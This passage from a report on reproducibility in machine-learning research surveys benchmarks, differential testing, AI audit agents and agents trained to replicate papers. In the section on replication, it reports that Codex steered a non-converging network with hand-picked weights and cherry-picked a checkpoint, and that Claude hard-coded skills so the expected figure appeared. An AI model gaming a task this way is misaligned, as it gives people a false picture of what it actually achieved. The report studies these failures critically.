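*Open RL Benchmark* (2024) is a public collection of more than 25,000 training runs from CleanRL and other libraries, with the settings, software versions and full learning curve of each. Researchers can download a baseline's runs instead of copying an average from a published table. Full curves would have helped in comparing CURL and DER, whose published scores came from different points in training, because researchers could have scored both agents the same way. Tracking runs is less useful for finding implementation tricks, because it records only the values that the programmer exposed as settings. The official PPO code used a fixed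 constant for Adam's epsilon, so a record of its settings would not include it.

*Cleanba* (2023), from some of the same developers, removes a hidden variable from distributed training, in which some processors play the game while others update the network. The processors playing the game may use a policy that is several updates old, depending on how fast the machines are. Two laboratories with the same code and settings can therefore train on different data. Cleanba fixes the delay at one update, which makes learning curves more similar across different hardware. This is a good remedy for problems with rerunning code, but readers still have to find out what the code does.

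Differential testing is better at exposing tricks. The tester runs two programs that should be equivalent on the same input and investigates any disagreement, without needing to know the right answer in advance. Hundal and colleagues used it to compare PPO programs by training them fully, which took thousands of GPU-hours. A single calculation on one made-up data point would expose some differences in less than a second. In the value-clipping example, where the old prediction is 60, the new prediction is 59, the target is 75 and the limit is 0.2, the official formula gives an error of 256 and the one in Stable-Baselines3 gives (59.8 − 75)², or about 231.

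Differential testing finds only the differences between two libraries, so it will miss a trick that both copied from the same source, such as ppo2.

### Agents that read the code

Reading someone else's code is slow for a person, but AI agents can now do it with little effort, which led to a series of large audits in 2026. AuditOwl flagged 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with code, a median of 7 per paper, and rated 388 of them as medium or high in severity. Most involved incomplete code or mismatches between the paper's description and the code. The system tried to refute each finding in a second pass before reporting it, and backed about half of the findings with an executable check.

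Eleven machine learning researchers then evaluated 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and 10% either incorrect or trivial. This is impressive, and a mismatch between paper and code is close to the definition of an implementation trick. But the evaluation measures how often AuditOwl's reports are right, not how much AuditOwl misses. AuditOwl can also miss a trick because it doesn't contradict the paper. For example, the PPO paper doesn't mention gradient clipping, so code that clips gradients is consistent with it.

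Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, measured what agents overlook by using the complaints that people post on GitHub when they can't get a paper's code working. They collected 7,553 complaints about 1,149 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, then gave agents each paper and its code as it stood before any fix, without the complaints. The agents couldn't run anything or go online. Each agent had to list the problems that users would probably report, and a language model compared the first ten with the actual complaints.

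The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, found something related to at least one real complaint in 89.7% of the ICLR 2026 papers. This figure, reported in the abstract, counts loose matches, since a "related" finding may concern a different fault in the same evaluation script. The agent identified the same problem with the same trigger for 59.7% of papers, and for only 25.4% of individual complaints.

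In every group of papers, more than half of the complaints were about set-ups that were silently wrong rather than crashes. These faults are the most like implementation tricks, because the program still finishes and prints a plausible number. Li and colleagues report that agents are best at finding visible failures and struggle with less visible ones, so they are weakest at finding these silent faults.

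The study's low rate of false alarms, 3.5% for the best agent, also covers only one kind of error. Li and colleagues gave agents code in which the authors had already fixed a known fault and counted how often the agents still reported that fault. They did not count other problems that the agents invented, so the rate may understate false alarms overall.

A different kind of checker looks for objective errors in the paper itself. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that one built on GPT-5 flagged at least one error in 99.2% of the AI papers it examined, and that mathematics and formulas accounted for 54% of the errors. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* reports that experts confirmed 263 of 316 sampled findings, or 83%. The checker missed about 40% of real errors. It is also unsuited to finding a line of code that the paper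 never mentions.

### Agents that run the code

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the research site alphaXiv organized the largest attempt to rerun papers. Under the rules in Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), anyone could use a coding agent to rerun experiments from a paper accepted by ICML and publish a logbook of the results between July 15 and August 2, 2026. An automated judge then assessed each logbook claim by claim. The prizes were credits for computing time, including $500 for the best falsification or negative result.

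The outcome appears in a post by Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. The 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers:

| Result | Papers | Share of 2,226 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | about 1,135 | 51% |
| Every claim reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | about 510 | 23% |
| Independent teams disagreed | 242 | 11% |

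The rows overlap because a paper can have one claim verified and another falsified. The organizers extracted 35,908 claims, about 16 per paper. A paper counts toward the 23% if even one of its claims was falsified, and toward the 51% if even one was verified.

"Falsified" can mean very different things. In an entry called *Falsification logbook*, an agent marked all six claims of a paper on relational reasoning as false within seconds, without running a language model. It recalculated the paper's own numbers and found, for instance, a drop of about 35% where the paper gives 45%. If the recalculation is right, the paper needs correcting, but the underlying experiment might be sound. Abid also reports that reviewers disproved some of the claimed falsifications.

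Small experiments were common too. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the organizers' instructions to agents, required a substantial experiment wherever one was feasible and a "toy" label where it wasn't. A toy experiment could be far from the original. In one participant's *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, the agent gave a model ten problems and checked whether extra attempts solved more of them, as a stand-in for testing papers whose methods may need reinforcement learning or access to the weights. The participant expected one point for each toy result and two for each verified claim.

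Some of the confirmed faults are implementation problems of the kind this report covers. In one paper, the loss function in the code differed from the one in the theory. In another, padding tokens had distorted the evaluation, a problem similar to the padding issue Huang and colleagues met when they rebuilt OpenAI's summarizer. Authors whom the organizers contacted had confirmed several findings and begun corrections.

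In July 2026, SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, audited the 168 papers that ICML had chosen for oral presentation, the top 0.7% of 23,918 submissions. Its agents downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments, and compared the results with those in the papers. They reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only 8 papers, and more than 40% in 34.

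Accounts of the audit disagree about how many papers those 8 should be counted out of. Synced (机器之心), in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), uses the 105 papers whose experiments SAI ran. QbitAI uses the 92 papers that had at least five checkable claims, and counts the other 58 (92 − 34) as not reproduced. QbitAI's version is more likely to be right, because Synced also mentions that SAI calculated separate scores for papers with at least one, three and five checkable claims, and the counts of 34 and 8 could come from the last group. The best figure is therefore 8 of 92, or 8.7%, though using 105 papers gives a similar 7.6%. Dividing by all 168 gives 4.8%, which is misleading because SAI never ran the experiments in 63 of those papers.

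Neither audit's published results separate reinforcement learning from the rest of machine learning, so they can't show whether it is less reproducible than other areas or whether unreported tricks contributed to its failures.

### What a failed audit can mean

The median paper in SAI's audit had 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced. When SAI excluded experiments that it hadn't run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for, the median rose to between 42% and 50%, so a large part of the apparent failure came from the limits of the audit.

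The two audits supply examples of most of the ways to fail:

| Possible cause | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The paper is wrong | A paper advertised training 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released model had 6.31% trained | The authors' confirmation |
| Files are missing | A paper had a table of scores from a judge model that its code didn't include | The missing files |
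| Something has disappeared | Four papers depended on models that are no longer available | Possibly nothing |
| Too little computing power | The most expensive paper would cost nearly $2.2 million to rerun | A full-scale run |
| The agent made a mistake | Independent teams disagreed about 242 papers (though some may have run smaller experiments) | Another attempt, checked by a person |

Auditors can fail to confirm a true claim because they lack the necessary files, hardware or skill. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are true, and auditors can confirm 60% of the true claims and none of the false ones. They would confirm 48 claims and fail to confirm 52, of which only 20 (38%) would be false.

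Auditing is harder in reinforcement learning. If a paper reports the average of five seeds and the auditor trains one agent, that agent will score below the published average about half the time, even if the paper is correct. Shortening the training to save money can also reverse a ranking. SimPLe's large advantage over PPO at 100,000 steps had vanished by 500,000.

Passing an audit also doesn't show that a paper has explained its results correctly. An agent that reran the PPO paper's experiments with the official code could verify that PPO outscored its rivals, but the paper's explanation would still be incomplete. In the invented example of 100 research projects, 32 papers credited a useless idea because the baseline lacked a trick. Most of them would pass an audit, since their methods did score higher and the results that tricks produce are usually repeatable.

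### Training agents to replicate papers

Replication is a better test of whether a paper is complete than rerunning its code, but it is much harder. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents 20 ICML papers to replicate from scratch and divided the work into thousands of small tasks with clear criteria, so that an agent could earn partial credit.

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (August 2026), Falck, Sabri and colleagues trained an agent to replicate published results. They made 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers by blacking out one results figure at a time. The agent has 60 minutes, internet access and one-seventh of a graphics processor to recreate each missing figure. If the original experiment is too large, the agent has to design a smaller one that is faithful to it.

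Their agent, Faraday, is a language model with 27 billion parameters that delegates programming to OpenAI's much larger Codex. The team trained it with a modified version of GRPO. Another copy of Codex judged each attempt using the original figure and a separate list of criteria for each task, and it could rerun the agent's code. It scored each attempt three times to reduce noise. It also estimated how much each step had contributed, and GRPO used these estimates to weight some steps more than others.

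Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex working alone on 73% of the machine learning tasks, but it had trained on those. On tasks from scientific applications of AI, which it hadn't seen, it outscored both on 60%. Its average lead there was 6% over Claude and 8% over Codex.

The value of these scores depends on the judge. Falck and colleagues asked 20 researchers, all with doctorates or working towards one, to rank the agents' attempts. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between the judge and the researchers, τ was 0.19, so they agreed on about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Two researchers agreed with each other on about 65%. The tasks were those on which two versions of the judge disagreed most, so they were probably harder than average. Even so,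 experts evidently have trouble agreeing on what a good replication is.

In a separate comparison, the researchers preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases. Falck and colleagues had picked cases where the judge already gave Faraday a clear lead, and they say the result doesn't show which agent people would prefer on average.

The untrained agents' failures are more instructive than their scores. In one task, a neural network had to learn to produce a regular rhythm, but training didn't converge. Codex steered the network towards the right behaviour with hand-picked starting weights and extra loss terms, then chose a point in training where the output looked good. In another task, the paper's agent was supposed to learn crafting skills and reuse them on new tasks, but Claude wrote the skills into the program by hand. Codex and Claude had in effect added unreported tricks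 to produce the expected figure, and a reader who saw only the figure would have judged the attempt a success.

Such agents may also fail to expose missing details because they can fill them in from their training. All the agents did better on older papers, and Falck and colleagues suspect that the models had learned more about those papers in training. An agent asked to rebuild PPO from its 2017 paper has probably seen dozens of public versions of the code. It might scale the rewards, shrink the last layer's weights and match the published score, although nothing in the paper told it to take those steps. Raff avoided looking at authors' code for this reason, but it is hard to make a language model forget code it has seen. Agents should therefore be most useful for detecting missing details in new papers, although they have the most difficulty reproducing those.

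### Does cheap replication change the incentives?

A conference could afford to have an agent inspect every submission without running anything, but could rerun very few of them. An inspection by the best agent in *ReproRepo* cost an average of $1.26, so inspecting all 23,918 submissions to ICML 2026 would have cost about $30,000 if every one had included code. SAI estimates that fully rerunning an oral paper would cost a median of about $8,900, roughly 7,000 times as much as an inspection, and that 17 of the 105 papers would cost more than $100,000 each.

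Checking code against the paper before acceptance could give authors a reason to disclose tricks, because reviewers could ask about each mismatch. Iversen and colleagues intend AuditOwl for this use and for authors who want to check their own code before submitting. SAI and Hugging Face did their audits after ICML had accepted the papers, so the results could embarrass authors but not affect the decision.

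Audits may also discourage authors from releasing code. Of SAI's 168 papers, 64 had no public code, and an auditor who depends on code can find nothing wrong with them. If audits become common and only papers with code can fail, withholding code becomes safer than releasing it. Hugging Face avoided this by telling agents to try writing their own implementation when there was no code. Conferences could instead treat missing code as a failed check, with exceptions for authors who have a good reason.

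People who check results also respond to rewards. Giving them points per claim favours quick arithmetic and toy experiments over a month spent on one baseline. A prize for the best falsification encourages them to look for errors, but also tempts them to declare one too early.

The proposal for a "Refutations and Critiques" conference track responds to a complaint that researchers who critique papers have had little to gain. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that when a flawed paper is accepted or wins a prize, it encourages less rigorous work and wastes the time of those who build on it. They cite a privacy paper that won an award at ICML 2022 and was publicly contested by other researchers. A track with its own reviewers would give critiques a recognized place in the conference and give critics a publication. It could expose tricks directly, because a typical critique is that the baseline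 lacked the tricks used in the new method. It might also attract weak attacks on good papers, so reviewers would have to check the critiques as carefully as the original papers.

NeurIPS now has something close to a track for refutations. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), which has invited people to retest published work since 2018, is an official track at this year's conference, with talks and posters scheduled for December 10. Authors must first get their paper accepted by a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* welcomes studies that confirm a result as well as those that don't, so critics have less reason to exaggerate than they would in a track devoted to refutations. The track's prizes suggest that critical work can win recognition. The best paper award went to the AuditOwl study, and one of two outstanding paper awards went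 to Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch for a critique of a popular method of sampling text from language models.

The track accepted only 16 papers, though, and just one mentions reinforcement learning in its title. That paper reproduces an offline method called FairDICE. At that rate, people will never publish checks of most papers in the field.

AI agents that write papers might develop better habits than people, since they don't compete for jobs. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents in 35 laboratories wrote and reviewed one another's studies for twelve weeks. They kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files that produced them. Agents in the first laboratory made 32 public corrections to their own studies before publication. But people chose the topics and supplied the budgets, and an agent working for a researcher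 who needs a publication may behave differently.

An agent that lists the differences between a paper and its code, switches each one off, and retrains would expose tricks most directly. Neither of the large 2026 audits was designed to run this kind of ablation on unreported details. A program with nine tricks would need ten versions, or 160 runs per task with 16 seeds each. That is feasible for Hopper or CartPole, but less so for 57 Atari games. For a language model that takes 640 GPU-hours to train once, 160 runs would take more than 100,000 GPU-hours.
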